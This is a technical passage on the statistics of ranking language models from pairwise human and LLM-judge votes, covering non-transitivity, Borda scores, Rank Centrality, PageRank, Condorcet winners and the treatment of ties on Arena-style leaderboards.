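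Some of the clearest evidence of circular preferences comes from language models acting as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had two OpenAI models compare answers from four sets of three models. The prompts came from AlpacaEval, which ranks models by their win rate against one fixed baseline. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 4% to 8% of prompts, most often when all three models were similar in quality. The weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts were non-transitive on 21% to 23%. Position bias was part of the cause, since both judges often changed their verdict when the answers swapped places. But GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts were also non-transitive on some prompts where the order made no difference.

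Averaging over prompts removed the cycles. Xu and colleagues found none among 20 models when GPT-4-Turbo judged each pair in both orders. The product rule still failed slightly. GPT-4-Turbo was even with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so under the rule GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but its measured win rate was 72%. Discrepancies of this size can reorder a leaderboard that compares every model with a single baseline. When each of the 20 models was used as the baseline in turn, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

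*Close and Sort* (Liu, Chen and Yan, 2026) found a cycle in 34.7% of 3,600 small comparisons by LLM judges. Each comparison covered seven closely matched models and only five questions. The judge gave every answer its own quality score, so no single question could produce a cycle. The cycles came from counting wins across the five questions, where both chance and real differences between questions can create them.

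Human votes provide little evidence of cycles. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) reports one cycle among the lower-ranked of 20 models in an early set of 33,000 Arena conversations. The set averages about 174 votes per pair of models, few enough that sampling error could reverse a close match. Xing's result covers more votes, but it concerns loop sums, which can differ from zero without a cycle.

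Bakshi and colleagues ran a more direct test by fitting a model that allows cycles to Arena's votes. The simplest version of such a model gives each language model two numbers, x and y, and sets the log-odds that A beats B to x<sub>A</sub>y<sub>B</sub> − y<sub>A</sub>x<sub>B</sub>. The richer version they fitted gained almost nothing on held-out data and did worse than plain Bradley-Terry on unseen pairs. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposed a model of this type for training on preferences, and built its cyclic test data by selecting answers whose ratings on different criteria formed a loop. Such data can be used to test whether a method can represent cycles, but not to estimate how common cycles are.

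If large cycles were common among Arena's models, a method designed to capture them should have predicted votes better. So cycles probably don't cause much error in the overall ranking. They could still be common on individual prompts, but prompts repeat too rarely on Arena for us to tell from its votes.

Failing to find cycles doesn't prove that none exist. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) presents a test whose null hypothesis is that transitivity fails, the reverse of the usual one, so rejecting it is evidence that transitivity holds. The test assumes an equal number of votes on every pair of models, so it doesn't yet apply to a leaderboard like Arena's.

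### Differences between prompts

The Bradley-Terry model can hold exactly on every prompt and still fail when votes are pooled across prompts. Suppose half of all prompts ask for code and half for poems. Model A is slightly better than a related model, B, at both. Model C, from another lab, is poor at code and excellent at poems.

| | Code | Poems | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 62% | 62% | 62% |
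| A beats C | 88% | 12% | 50% |
| B beats C | 82% | 8% | 45% |

The product rule holds within each kind of prompt, but not overall. The results against C imply that A beats B 55% of the time, but the true figure is 62%. The siblings look as if they had a k above 1 because they are good and bad at the same kinds of prompt, not because anyone judges similar answers more sharply.

To check whether this could explain their result, Bakshi and colleagues grouped the prompts of the 2025 votes into 20 topics and let each model's score vary by topic. The multipliers rose to 1.46 for versions, 1.20 for sizes and 1.24 for models from one lab, instead of disappearing. The topics are coarse, though, and models may differ a lot within each one.

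An experiment with LLM judges suggests that finer differences matter. Four judges chose the best of three answers to each of 200 prompts. Sometimes two answers came from siblings and the third from an outsider, and sometimes an unrelated model of similar strength replaced the second sibling. With choices pooled over prompts, the second sibling took votes mainly from the first, and the log-odds of the outsider against the first sibling were 0.10 higher (95% interval 0.05 to 0.16) than with the unrelated model. Within individual prompts, the difference was only 0.03 (−0.03 to 0.09). At least for these judges, part of the similarity effect may therefore come from siblings being strong and weak on the same prompts.

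Prompt differences can also reverse a preference. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, divided Arena votes by the language of the prompt and calculated how often two different language groups, drawn in proportion to their size, would disagree about which of two models is better. For the five most disputed pairs of models, the groups would disagree 42% to 47% of the time. Typical disagreement must be lower, because these are the most extreme pairs and win rates in small language groups are noisy. Still, users writing in languages other than English clearly favoured Gemini 2.0 Flash over Claude Opus 4 Thinking, even though Claude Opus 4 Thinking was the stronger model overall.

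A model can lead the overall ranking without being the best choice for either code or poems, so someone with one use in mind is better off with a ranking for that kind of prompt.

### Differences between voters

Language is a property of the prompt, but it also depends on the person who wrote it. Two people may disagree about the same pair of answers because one wants brevity and the other wants detail. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) shows what a ranking can miss when voters differ in this way.

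Suppose two populations choose among six models, numbered 1 to 6. In the first, 60% of people rank the models from 1 to 6, and the other 40% rank them in reverse order. The second has ten equal groups, each with a different ranking. For every pair of models, 60% of people in each population prefer the lower-numbered one, so the votes look the same and Bradley-Terry produces the same ranking.

If people try only the top three models, everyone in the second population finds their favourite, but 40% of the first population finds only the three models they like least. The ranking describes the majority correctly in both cases, since 60% of people do prefer model 1 to model 6. But a reader can't tell from the leaderboard whether the other 40% are scattered or form a bloc with opposite tastes.

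Haghtalab and colleagues use a standard called local stability to detect a neglected bloc. A list of the top k models (k is now the length of the list) is locally stable if no more than 1/k of the voters prefer any single model outside the list to every model on it. In the first population, 40% of voters prefer model 6 to all of the top three. That is more than a third, so the list is not locally stable.

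To see whether this could happen on Arena, the researchers used the 2025 votes to simulate voters. They took the 20 highest-ranked models and the 20 largest prompt categories, computed a Bradley-Terry ranking for each category, and created a group of voters whose rankings varied around it. When voters stayed close to their group's ranking, the overall Bradley-Terry ranking failed the test for the top four and the top five. With more variation it failed only for the top five, and with the most variation it passed at every list length, because no large group still agreed on a neglected model. The researchers' two alternative ranking methods passed at every length in all cases.

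A Bradley-Terry ranking can therefore neglect a sizeable group under fairly realistic conditions. The simulation doesn't show that Arena's voters divide this way, because its groups come from categories of prompt, and the same person may ask for both code and poems. It also gives each voter a fixed ranking of the models, while a real voter's preference can change with the prompt and with chance variation in the answers.

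Finding real blocs would take several votes from each person, since single votes from strangers look the same in both populations. The alternative methods also need several votes per person, because they choose which pairs to show each person partly from that person's earlier votes. They therefore can't run on the records Arena has already collected.

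## Win rates, Rank Centrality and other definitions of the best model

We can define a ranking target directly from the win probabilities, without assuming that one score per model explains the votes. The target then means the same thing whether or not the probabilities follow the product rule. The Borda score, the log-odds projection and Rank Centrality are three such targets. In the three-model example, where A beats B 55% of the time, A beats C 70% and B beats C 90%, all three rank B first. A variant of Rank Centrality ranks A first because of a seemingly minor technical step.

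### Average win rate

A model's Borda score is its average win probability against the other K − 1 models:

Borda<sub>j</sub> = (1/(K − 1)) Σ<sub>k≠j</sub> P(j beats k)

A has a Borda score of 0.625, B 0.675 and C 0.20. The name comes from an 18th-century voting rule in which each voter ranks all the candidates and gives each one a point for every candidate ranked below it. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) explains that ranking candidates by total points is the same as ranking them by the average probability that voters prefer them to each of the others.

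The Borda score is the easiest target to interpret. It is the chance that a person prefers a model's answer to that of a randomly chosen rival.

The drawback of the Borda score is that it needs a win probability for every pair. The share of votes a model has won is a different quantity unless all pairs meet equally often. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) reports a simulation with 400 items that followed the Bradley-Terry model exactly, where each item met only a random subset of the others. Ranking by the share of comparisons won left an error that never disappeared, however many times each compared pair met, presumably because some items had faced harder opponents. A board with 427 models and many retired ones has similar gaps. Filling them in takes some kind of statistical model, so an estimate of the Borda score usually relies on assumptions that its definition doesn't need.

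### Projecting the log-odds onto one score per model

We can also average log-odds instead of probabilities. Let ℓ<sub>jk</sub> be the true log-odds that j beats k, and look for scores r, summing to zero, whose differences come as close as possible to these log-odds:

minimise Σ<sub>j&lt;k</sub> (ℓ<sub>jk</sub> − (r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>k</sub>))²

At the minimum, the slope with respect to r<sub>j</sub> is zero, so the differences r<sub>j</sub> − r<sub>k</sub>, summed over all rivals k, equal the sum of j's log-odds. Because the scores add up to zero, the sum of differences is just K times r<sub>j</sub>. The solution is therefore

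r<sub>j</sub> = (1/K) Σ<sub>k≠j</sub> ℓ<sub>jk</sub>

A's score is (0.20 + 0.85)/3, or 0.35, and B's is (−0.20 + 2.20)/3, or 0.67. C gets −1.01.

If the Bradley-Terry model holds, its scores reproduce every ℓ<sub>jk</sub> exactly, so the projection returns them. Otherwise, the projection can only approximate the ℓ<sub>jk</sub>, and its scores differ from the maximum-likelihood scores. Here it puts B 55 points ahead of A, compared with 26 in the maximum-likelihood fit. The maximum-likelihood fit is off by about 9 percentage points in probability for every pair. The projection is off by 0.52 in log-odds for every pair, which is 13 percentage points for a close match like A against B but 6 for B against C. Lopsided pairs therefore have more influence on the projection than on the maximum-likelihood fit.

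Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, developed this kind of projection for ranking data and proposed reporting the leftover errors as a "certificate of reliability". If these errors are small, one score per model describes the comparisons well. If they are large, the comparisons contain too much circular inconsistency for any single ranking to be reasonable. When the inconsistency lies mostly within triangles of closely ranked items, the order of those items is in doubt, but the broad ranking can still be sound.

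In our example, the scores account for 86% of the squared log-odds, but with only three models, a high percentage can easily arise by chance. *Likelihood-Free Significant Rankability Test through Hodge Projection* (2026) proposes keeping the size of every margin, choosing each winner by a fair coin toss, and comparing the resulting fits with the observed one. For our three margins, half of the possible outcomes fit at least as well as the real one. Even a significant result would show only that the data contain more ranking structure than coin tosses would produce, and one score per model could still be too few.

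### Rank Centrality as a random walk

Rank Centrality, which Negahban, Oh and Shah introduced, gives more credit for beating strong models. To see how it works, imagine a person who uses one model at a time and keeps looking for a better one:

1. The person starts with any model.
2. At each step, they pick one of the other models at random, with equal chances.
3. They compare one answer from each, switch if the rival's answer wins, and otherwise stay.

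The score of a model is the share of time that the person spends with it in the long run. When there are K models and every pair can meet, the chance of moving from model i to model j is

P<sub>ij</sub> = P(j beats i)/(K − 1)

If some pairs of models have never been compared, Negahban and colleagues divide by the largest number of opponents any model has had. Dividing by each model's own number of opponents would favour models with more opponents.

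The table gives the chances for the three-model example.

| Current model | Next: A | Next: B | Next: C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.225 | 0.150 |
| B | 0.275 | 0.675 | 0.050 |
| C | 0.350 | 0.450 | 0.200 |

From A, the person picks B half the time and prefers B's answer in 45% of those comparisons, so the chance of moving from A to B is 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The diagonal entries are the chances of staying with the current model. They equal the Borda scores because the person stays whenever the current model beats a random rival.

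In the long run, the share of time at each model must equal the share that flows into it:

π<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> π<sub>i</sub> P<sub>ij</sub>

The solution is 0.436 for A, 0.454 for B and 0.110 for C. These values satisfy the equation for A, for example, because 0.436 × 0.625 + 0.454 × 0.275 + 0.110 × 0.350 = 0.436.

### Why the walk recovers Bradley-Terry scores

Suppose the Bradley-Terry model holds. Write w<sub>j</sub> for e raised to the power β<sub>j</sub>, so that j beats i with probability w<sub>j</sub>/(w<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>), and write d for the number we divide by. For any two models that have met,

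w<sub>i</sub> P<sub>ij</sub> = w<sub>i</sub> w<sub>j</sub> / (d (w<sub>i</sub> + w<sub>j</sub>)) = w<sub>j</sub> P<sub>ji</sub>

The expression in the middle stays the same if we swap i and j, which is why the two sides are equal. It means that a walker who divides their time in proportion to w moves from i to j exactly as often as from j to i. Probability theorists call this detailed balance. Adding up over all i gives

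Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> P<sub>ij</sub> = w<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> P<sub>ji</sub> = w<sub>j</sub>

because the chances of all the possible moves from j, including staying, add up to 1. Shares proportional to w therefore reproduce themselves at every step. If a chain of comparisons links all the models, no other shares do, so these are the Rank Centrality scores. Their logarithms are the Bradley-Terry scores, up to the usual arbitrary constant.

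The odds used earlier to illustrate the product rule (2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1) give the three models weights of 6, 3 and 1, so the walker spends 60%, 30% and 10% of its time on them.

Detailed balance is possible only if the product rule holds. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023) point out in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* that probability theorists know the product rule as a test for detailed balance. Our original example breaks the rule, so the walker moves from B to A on 12.5% of steps but from A to B on 9.8%. This net flow from B to A continues to C and then back to B.

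When the Bradley-Terry model holds, Rank Centrality seems to lose little accuracy. In Negahban and colleagues' simulations, its error was effectively the same as that of maximum likelihood. They also proved that, for randomly chosen pairs, it needs only slightly more comparisons than the minimum needed to link all the items. Its rankings can still be unreliable when data are sparse. On results from the 2002 NASCAR season, the basic method gave the top two places to drivers who had each entered only one race. To correct this, the researchers add a small number of imaginary wins to both sides of every pair.

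### PageRank and the length of a visit

PageRank, the algorithm behind Google's original search engine, also scores items by a random walk. An imaginary reader follows links from page to page, and the pages the reader visits most often rank highest. To rank models this way, we can treat each loss as a link from the loser to the winner.

Frauen and colleagues use a version of Rank Centrality that sets the walker's chance of staying to zero and rescales the other chances so that they add up to 1. A loses 45% of its comparisons with B and 30% of those with C, so from A the walker goes to B 60% of the time and to C 40%. From B, the walker goes to A 85% of the time. The table compares the resulting scores with those of the other targets.

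| Target | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda score | 0.625 | 0.675 | 0.200 | B |
| Log-odds projection | 0.35 | 0.67 | −1.01 | B |
| Rank Centrality, original | 0.436 | 0.454 | 0.110 | B |
| Rank Centrality, rescaled | 0.409 | 0.370 | 0.221 | A |

A moves ahead because the rescaled walk ranks models by how often the person arrives at them, regardless of how long each visit lasts. In the original walk, the person also arrives at A more often than at B, in the ratio 0.409 to 0.370. But a random rival beats A 37.5% of the time and B only 32.5%, so the average visit lasts 2.67 steps at A and 3.08 at B. The original walk ranks models by total time, which is the number of visits multiplied by their average length, and this puts B ahead of A. Rescaling discards how often a model loses and keeps only which rivals it loses to.

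We can recover the original scores, apart from a constant, by dividing each rescaled score by the sum of the model's chances of losing to each rival (0.75 for A, 0.65 for B and 1.60 for C). Selby (2024), in *PageRank and the Bradley-Terry model*, proves a related result for tables of wins. When the Bradley-Terry model fits the table perfectly, dividing each item's PageRank by its losses gives the Bradley-Terry scores. Two researchers proposed this corrected measure for ranking scientific journals in 1976, before PageRank existed.

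This result applies to PageRank without its random jumps. Google's version also sends the reader to a random page, conventionally 15% of the time, so that the walk can move between parts of the web that no links connect. Selby notes that these jumps break the connection with Bradley-Terry.

The rescaling can badly distort the scores. With only two models, the walker alternates between them, so both score 0.5 even if one wins 99% of the votes. With more models, the order is still right if the Bradley-Terry model holds and every pair counts equally, but the gaps between scores shrink. The weights of 6, 3 and 1 become scores of 0.396, 0.381 and 0.223, so the first two models score almost the same even though the first is expected to win two-thirds of the votes between them.

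When the product rule fails, the rescaled version of Rank Centrality can rank a clear winner second. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 95% of the time, while B beats C 60% of the time. A wins both of its match-ups, and its Borda score is 0.75 against B's 0.525. The original Rank Centrality puts A first, but the rescaled version gives B 0.416 and A 0.371, because nine out of ten moves away from A lead to B. So although the rescaled version put A first in the earlier example, it doesn't always favor the model that wins its head-to-head match-ups.

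Hamilton and colleagues give a similar example from sport. In a tournament of five teams, team A beats everyone except team E, and E beats only A. Every walker who leaves A therefore goes to E, and PageRank ranks the two teams joint first. Dividing the scores by losses moves E down to third, and Bradley-Terry, which here ranks teams by number of wins, puts it joint last.

The original version seems at least as useful as the rescaled one for any question about language models. Anyone who publishes a leaderboard of "Rank Centrality" scores should at least state which version they used.

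### Averaging scores or pooling votes

The same formulas work for a single prompt or for all prompts together. Frauen and colleagues apply them prompt by prompt. They write μ(x) for the table of win probabilities on prompt x, choose a known function F that turns the table into scores, and average the scores over prompts:

θ = E[F(μ(X))]

They call θ a generalized average ranking score, or GARS. The Borda score, the log-odds projection and Rank Centrality are three choices of F, and F can also include weights for different kinds of tie. Estimating θ with valid intervals is a separate problem because nobody observes μ(x) directly.

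People can also design an F for their own purpose. Frauen and colleagues suggest scoring each model by its worst match-up, which is its lowest win probability against any rival. In the three-model example, this is 0.55 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.10 for C, so A comes first. They also suggest counting only wins above some threshold. With the threshold at 60%, A's narrow win over B does not count, so A and B tie with one win each.

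Averaging Borda scores over prompts gives the same result as pooling the prompts first, because the Borda score is itself an average of win probabilities. With the log-odds projection, the choice between averaging and pooling can reverse the ranking. Suppose there are only two models, A and B, and A wins 35% of the time on four-fifths of prompts and 99% of the time on the rest. Pooling the prompts puts B ahead, because A wins only 47.8% of the time overall, but averaging the log-odds scores over prompts puts A ahead.

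| | Four-fifths of prompts | One-fifth of prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's win probability | 35% | 99% | 47.8% |
| A's log-odds | −0.62 | 4.60 | +0.42 |

B wins most votes overall, but A has the higher average log-odds. A's lead of 0.42 converts to a 60% win probability, even though A wins fewer than half of the votes.

The two averages rank the models differently because log-odds grow without limit as a win probability approaches 100%. If A's win rate on the smaller group of prompts rose from 99% to 99.9%, its overall win rate would barely change, from 47.8% to 48.0%, but its average log-odds would more than double, to 0.89. Telling 99% from 99.9% would take hundreds of votes on prompts of that kind, so the average log-odds is hard to estimate well.

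Someone who will use one model for all these prompts and wants to please as many people as possible should therefore pool the votes and choose B. But averaging log-odds has an advantage when the Bradley-Terry model holds on each prompt but not overall. In the earlier example with code and poems, A beat its sibling B 62% of the time on both kinds of prompt, but the pooled results against C implied only 55%. Averaging the per-prompt scores recovers the 62%. Frauen and colleagues also average over both display orders, which exactly cancels position bias if being on the left adds a fixed amount to a model's log-odds.

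*Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) estimates Bradley-Terry scores for each prompt. This choice arises when those scores are combined into a ranking for a whole set of prompts, such as one user's chat history. The paper's main method pools the prompts by converting each prompt's scores into win probabilities, averaging these, and fitting a new Bradley-Terry model to the averages. The paper also discusses averaging the scores directly. The two methods can put different models first from the same predictions, so anyone presenting a ranking for "your prompts" needs to specify which method they used.

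### Head-to-head winners

In the three-model example, A is a Condorcet winner because it beats every rival head to head. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* calls a voting rule Condorcet consistent if it identifies such a winner whenever one exists. The Borda score, the projection and the original Rank Centrality are not Condorcet consistent, because they put B first in this example. The rescaled version also fails to put A first in the example where A beats C 95% of the time. Ranking models by their worst match-up is Condorcet consistent if we use the overall win probabilities. A Condorcet winner's worst result is above 50%. Every other model loses to the winner, so its worst result is below 50%.

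*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) uses an example with five people and three colours to argue that the Borda count's failure is counterintuitive. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two. Yet red wins the Borda count with 7 points, against 6 for blue and 2 for green, because everyone prefers red to green.

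Red is a defensible choice because nobody ranks it last, whereas two of the five people rank blue last. Borda gives some weight to how far down the list a minority puts the majority's favourite, which a count of head-to-head wins ignores. That may be an advantage when choosing a single default model for many users. It doesn't help someone who wants to know whether people prefer A to B, because the best quantity to estimate for that question is the win probability for that pair.

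### Which rivals are on the list

The argument for red depends on green. If we remove green, blue beats red by three votes to two, although nobody has changed their mind about red and blue. Similarly, if we remove C from the three-model example, A leads B on the Borda score, the projection and the original Rank Centrality. With ten copies of C, B's lead in Borda score grows from 5 percentage points to 17. Even the rescaled Rank Centrality, which ranks A above B when there is one C, ranks B above A once there are thirteen.

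Fleisig and colleagues tested how much this matters for Bradley-Terry rankings of 55 models, using a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. For each model, they looked for the rival whose presence helped it most and added up to ten copies of that rival, assuming each copy would get the same results as the original. Most models gained between one and seven places, and one rose from 19th to 4th. The easiest models to move were just below a cluster of others with slightly higher scores.

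They also found that including or excluding a whole family of existing models, such as the Claude models, moved some of the remaining models by up to four places relative to one another. Some of this movement is noise, since removing a family also removes its votes. But for 38% of models, adding or removing a single other model gave a bigger boost than the researchers could produce by removing the same number of votes at random.

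If the Bradley-Terry model held exactly and every pair counted equally, adding a weak model wouldn't change the true order of the others on any of these targets. The sensitivity to added models is therefore another symptom of misspecification, though sampling error also contributes. Fleisig and colleagues propose giving more weight to wins by highly ranked models. This cut the largest gain from copies from 15 places to 8, but the average gain rose slightly, from 2.74 to 2.81 places. A simpler option would be to compute Borda scores against a fixed, published list of opponents. New models then couldn't affect those already ranked, though someone would still have to choose the list.

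*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that Arena-style rankings should resist redundant prompts as well as redundant models. Redundant prompts are harder to handle, and voting theory offers little help because each additional ballot in an election is supposed to count. On Arena, a thousand similar prompts may come from one person trying to help a favourite model, or from a thousand people with the same need.

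### Cycles, and how often the choice matters

In the earlier three-way cycle, where two-thirds of people hold each preference, every model has a Borda score of 0.5, a projection score of 0 and a Rank Centrality of one-third. Three equally good models would get the same scores. The two cases differ in the projection's leftover part, which is zero for equal models but contains all of the squared log-odds for the cycle.

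In practice, the targets often agree. Frauen and colleagues computed the Borda score, the projection and their version of Rank Centrality for 20 models, using votes on 32,980 Arena prompts. All three rankings were largely consistent with an earlier published ranking, although the projection differed from it the most.

*DashArena* (2026), which ranks eight models by the data dashboards they build, reports that Bradley-Terry and average win rates give exactly the same order. The ranking uses 3,325 verdicts from an LLM judge on 120 tasks, close to the 3,360 that comparing every pair once on every task would produce. With such balanced data, the two methods have to give the same order, or very nearly the same, so their agreement is weaker evidence for the ranking than it seems. A more informative result is that giving every topic equal weight swapped only two closely matched models.

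If the product rule holds for the overall win probabilities, the Borda score, the projection and both versions of Rank Centrality rank the models in the same order, so nobody has to choose among them. This is one reason to keep Bradley-Terry. Another is that it gives a definite prediction for two models that have never been compared, which the Borda score can't do by itself.

Hamilton and colleagues collect other arguments for Bradley-Terry. It follows from requiring that each model's total number of wins contain all the information in the votes about its strength. Also, among all the win probabilities that would reproduce those totals, the Bradley-Terry ones have the greatest entropy, meaning that they add the least information beyond the totals. These are good reasons to use Bradley-Terry when votes are scarce. When two models have already been compared thousands of times, there is little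 reason to let their results against other models override those direct comparisons.

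## What a tie means and how to count it

The examples so far treat every vote as a win for one model, but many Arena votes are ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that roughly 30% to 40% of battles ended in ties in each of three Arena datasets, covering text, web search and images. How a leaderboard counts ties affects the gaps between scores and sometimes which model ranks first.

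Suppose 100 people compare models A and B. 30 vote for A, 20 vote for B and 50 call it a tie. More people prefer A than prefer B, but only 30% prefer A. A's lead ranges from 35 to 70 points, depending on how we count the ties.

### What a tied vote may record

A voter may choose a tie for any of four reasons. The two answers may be equally good, perhaps because one is clearer and the other more complete. The voter may not notice that one answer is slightly better, since finding a small mistake in a long program takes time. The prompt may be so easy that strong and weak models alike answer it correctly. Or both answers may be bad.

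Arena has a separate button for two bad answers, but a single "tie" button covers the other three cases. Some analyses merge the votes from the two buttons. Ties make up 20% of the 1.37 million Arena votes that Ameli and colleagues analysed. In the 1.8 million votes behind *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, ties make up 35% even when the two models are unrelated. Ameli and colleagues' data presumably left out the "both are bad" votes. If so, voters choose "both are bad" about as often as "tie".

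How we should count a tie depends on the reason for it. If the answers are equally good, the tie is evidence that the models are close, and it should bring their scores closer together. If the voter missed a difference between the answers, the tie is weaker evidence that the models are close. A tie on a very easy prompt gives almost no information about the gap between the models, so we could ignore it. If both answers are bad, the tie should perhaps count against both models when we compare them with the others on the leaderboard.

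### Counting the ties for one pair

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each model, following its 2024 paper. This gives model A 30 + 25 = 55 wins out of 100 and a lead of 35 points. The convention is still common. For example, *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) also splits ties equally before fitting Bradley-Terry scores.

The simplest alternative is to drop the ties. A then has 30 of 50 votes, or 60%, and leads by 70 points. This lead depends only on the split among people who chose a side, whereas the half-win lead also depends on how many people voted for a tie. If 90 of the 100 votes were ties and the other ten split six to four, A would still lead by 70 points with ties dropped, but by only 7 with ties counted as half-wins.

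Statisticians have also extended the Bradley-Terry model to predict ties. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) traces the idea to Glenn and David, who in 1960 added a threshold to Thurstone's model of varying performance. Rao and Kupper did the same for Bradley-Terry in 1967. In their model, the difference that a voter perceives varies around the true score gap d, and the voter picks a side only if the perceived difference is larger than a threshold η:

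P(A wins) = σ(d − η), P(B wins) = σ(−d − η)

The remaining probability goes to a tie. For our pair, the first expression must equal 0.3 and the second 0.2, so d − η is −0.85 and −d − η is −1.39. Solving for d and η gives a gap d of 0.27, or 47 points, and a threshold η of 1.12, or 194 points.

Davidson's model, from 1970, treats a tie as a third option with its own strength. The probabilities of the three outcomes are in the proportions

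A wins : B wins : tie = e<sup>β<sub>A</sub></sup> : e<sup>β<sub>B</sub></sup> : ν√(e<sup>β<sub>A</sub></sup> e<sup>β<sub>B</sub></sup>)

The parameter ν controls how common ties are. Two equally strong models tie half the time at ν = 2 and never at ν = 0. For our pair, ν is 50/√(30 × 20), or about 2.04. A must win 1.5 times as often as B, so A's lead is 70 points, the same as when we drop the ties.

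We can compare these treatments by how each would split the 50 undecided people if they had to pick a side. The four treatments give three different splits, because dropping the ties gives the same split as Davidson's model.

| Treatment | Undecided votes for A and B | A's total | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | 25 and 25 | 55% | 35 points |
| Rao-Kupper | 26.7 and 23.3 | 56.7% | 47 points |
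| Ties dropped | 30 and 20 | 60% | 70 points |
| Davidson | 30 and 20 | 60% | 70 points |

Arena could test these predictions by asking a sample of people who vote for a tie to choose anyway. Without such a test, how to count ties depends on what the reader wants to know. The 60% describes only the voters who saw a difference. Someone deciding whether A is worth a higher price should probably care more that half of the voters saw none.

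Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, derived how much the half-win method shrinks score gaps if the Rao-Kupper model is true. They studied data for training language models, in which people have to choose a side, and assumed that people who see no difference choose at random. On average, this has the same effect as giving each side half a win. With ν now standing for e<sup>η</sup>, the fitted gap is

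d + log[(2ν + (1 + ν²)e<sup>−d</sup>) / (1 + ν² + 2νe<sup>−d</sup>)]

The second term always has the opposite sign to d, so it shrinks the gap. With our pair's threshold, a true lead of 47 points becomes 35, a lead of 200 becomes 153, and a lead of 400 becomes 326. The lead never shrinks by more than 91 points. Two true leads of 200 points add up to 400, but the corresponding leads of 153 add up to about 307 rather than 326. The half-win shares therefore break the product rule slightly, even though the underlying scores add up exactly. Some of the misspecification in Arena's fit could come from the way it counts ties.

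### Fitting many models together

For a single pair of language models, Davidson's model gives the same scores as dropping ties, because its tie parameter ν can match the pair's tie rate exactly and the scores then depend only on the wins. When many language models share one ν, some pairs tie more often than ν predicts and others less often. The fitted scores shift to account for part of this difference, so they no longer match the scores from dropping ties.

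The likelihood shows how. The logarithm of the tie probability contains half of each model's score, so setting the slope for model j's score to zero gives

wins<sub>j</sub> + ½ ties<sub>j</sub> = expected wins<sub>j</sub> + ½ expected ties<sub>j</sub>

where the totals cover all of j's opponents. Davidson's model thus uses the same totals as the half-win method, although it converts them into scores differently. When every pair has the same number of votes, both methods rank the models by wins plus half their ties. If every pair instead has its own ν, the tie parameters fit the tie rates exactly, and the scores are the same as if we had dropped the ties.

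This can reverse a ranking. Suppose that a third model, C, joins A and B, and that 100 people vote on each pair.

| Pair | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| A and C | 18 | 4 | 78 |
| B and C | 60 | 20 | 20 |

Without the ties, the odds are 3 to 2 for A over B, 3 to 1 for B over C, and 4.5 to 1 for A over C. These odds obey the product rule exactly, and A leads B by 70 points. Counting each tie as half a win gives A 112 wins from its 200 votes and B 115, so B leads by 7 points. Davidson's model with a single tie parameter ν puts B ahead by about 15 points.

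A rarely beats or loses to C. If A and C are closely related models that often give nearly identical answers, their 78 ties shouldn't make A look worse than B. But someone replacing C with a better model might reasonably choose B, because 60 people preferred B's answer to C's and only 18 preferred A's to C's.

Real tie rates vary too much for one parameter to describe. Ameli and colleagues found that the original Rao-Kupper and Davidson models had errors of more than 10% on Arena's ties. They kept both formulas but let the tie parameter differ between pairs, building it from a few parameters for each language model. They fitted the original and extended versions to 90% of the data and predicted the number of ties for each pair in the remaining 10%. The typical error, weighted toward pairs with more votes, was 70 ties for Davidson's original model. Using ten tie parameters per language model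 cut this to 31, but using twenty raised it to 73, a sign of overfitting.

The extra tie parameters improved the fit more than they changed the rankings. The top language models kept stable positions across the statistical models that Ameli and colleagues compared, while lower-ranked language models moved more. The treatment of ties therefore probably affects the gaps between the leading language models more than their order.

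*Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley-Terry rankings performed poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties. Its comparisons come from automatic metrics, which often give two models the same score on classification tasks, so the result may not apply to human votes.

### Two good answers and two bad ones

Half-wins treat two excellent answers and two useless ones alike. Frauen and colleagues instead let each verdict have its own weight for each model. Their default weights for five possible verdicts on A and B are:

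| Verdict | Weight for A | Weight for B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 1 | 0 |
| B wins | 0 | 1 |
| Tie | ½ | ½ |
| Both good | 1 | 1 |
| Both bad | 0 | 0 |

If 30 of our 50 ties are "both good" and 20 are "both bad", A scores 30 + 30 = 60% and B scores 20 + 30 = 50%. These add up to 110% because a "both good" tie counts for both models and a "both bad" tie counts for neither. If all 50 ties were "both bad", A would score 30% and B 20%.

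A leads by ten percentage points in both cases, so these weights can't change the order when only two models are compared. With more models they can, because a model whose ties are mostly between good answers gains on one whose ties are mostly between bad answers. The weights also require people to agree on what counts as good, though comparisons were used partly to avoid needing a shared grading scale. Arena has no "both good" button, so on its data only the zero for "both are bad" would differ from half-wins.

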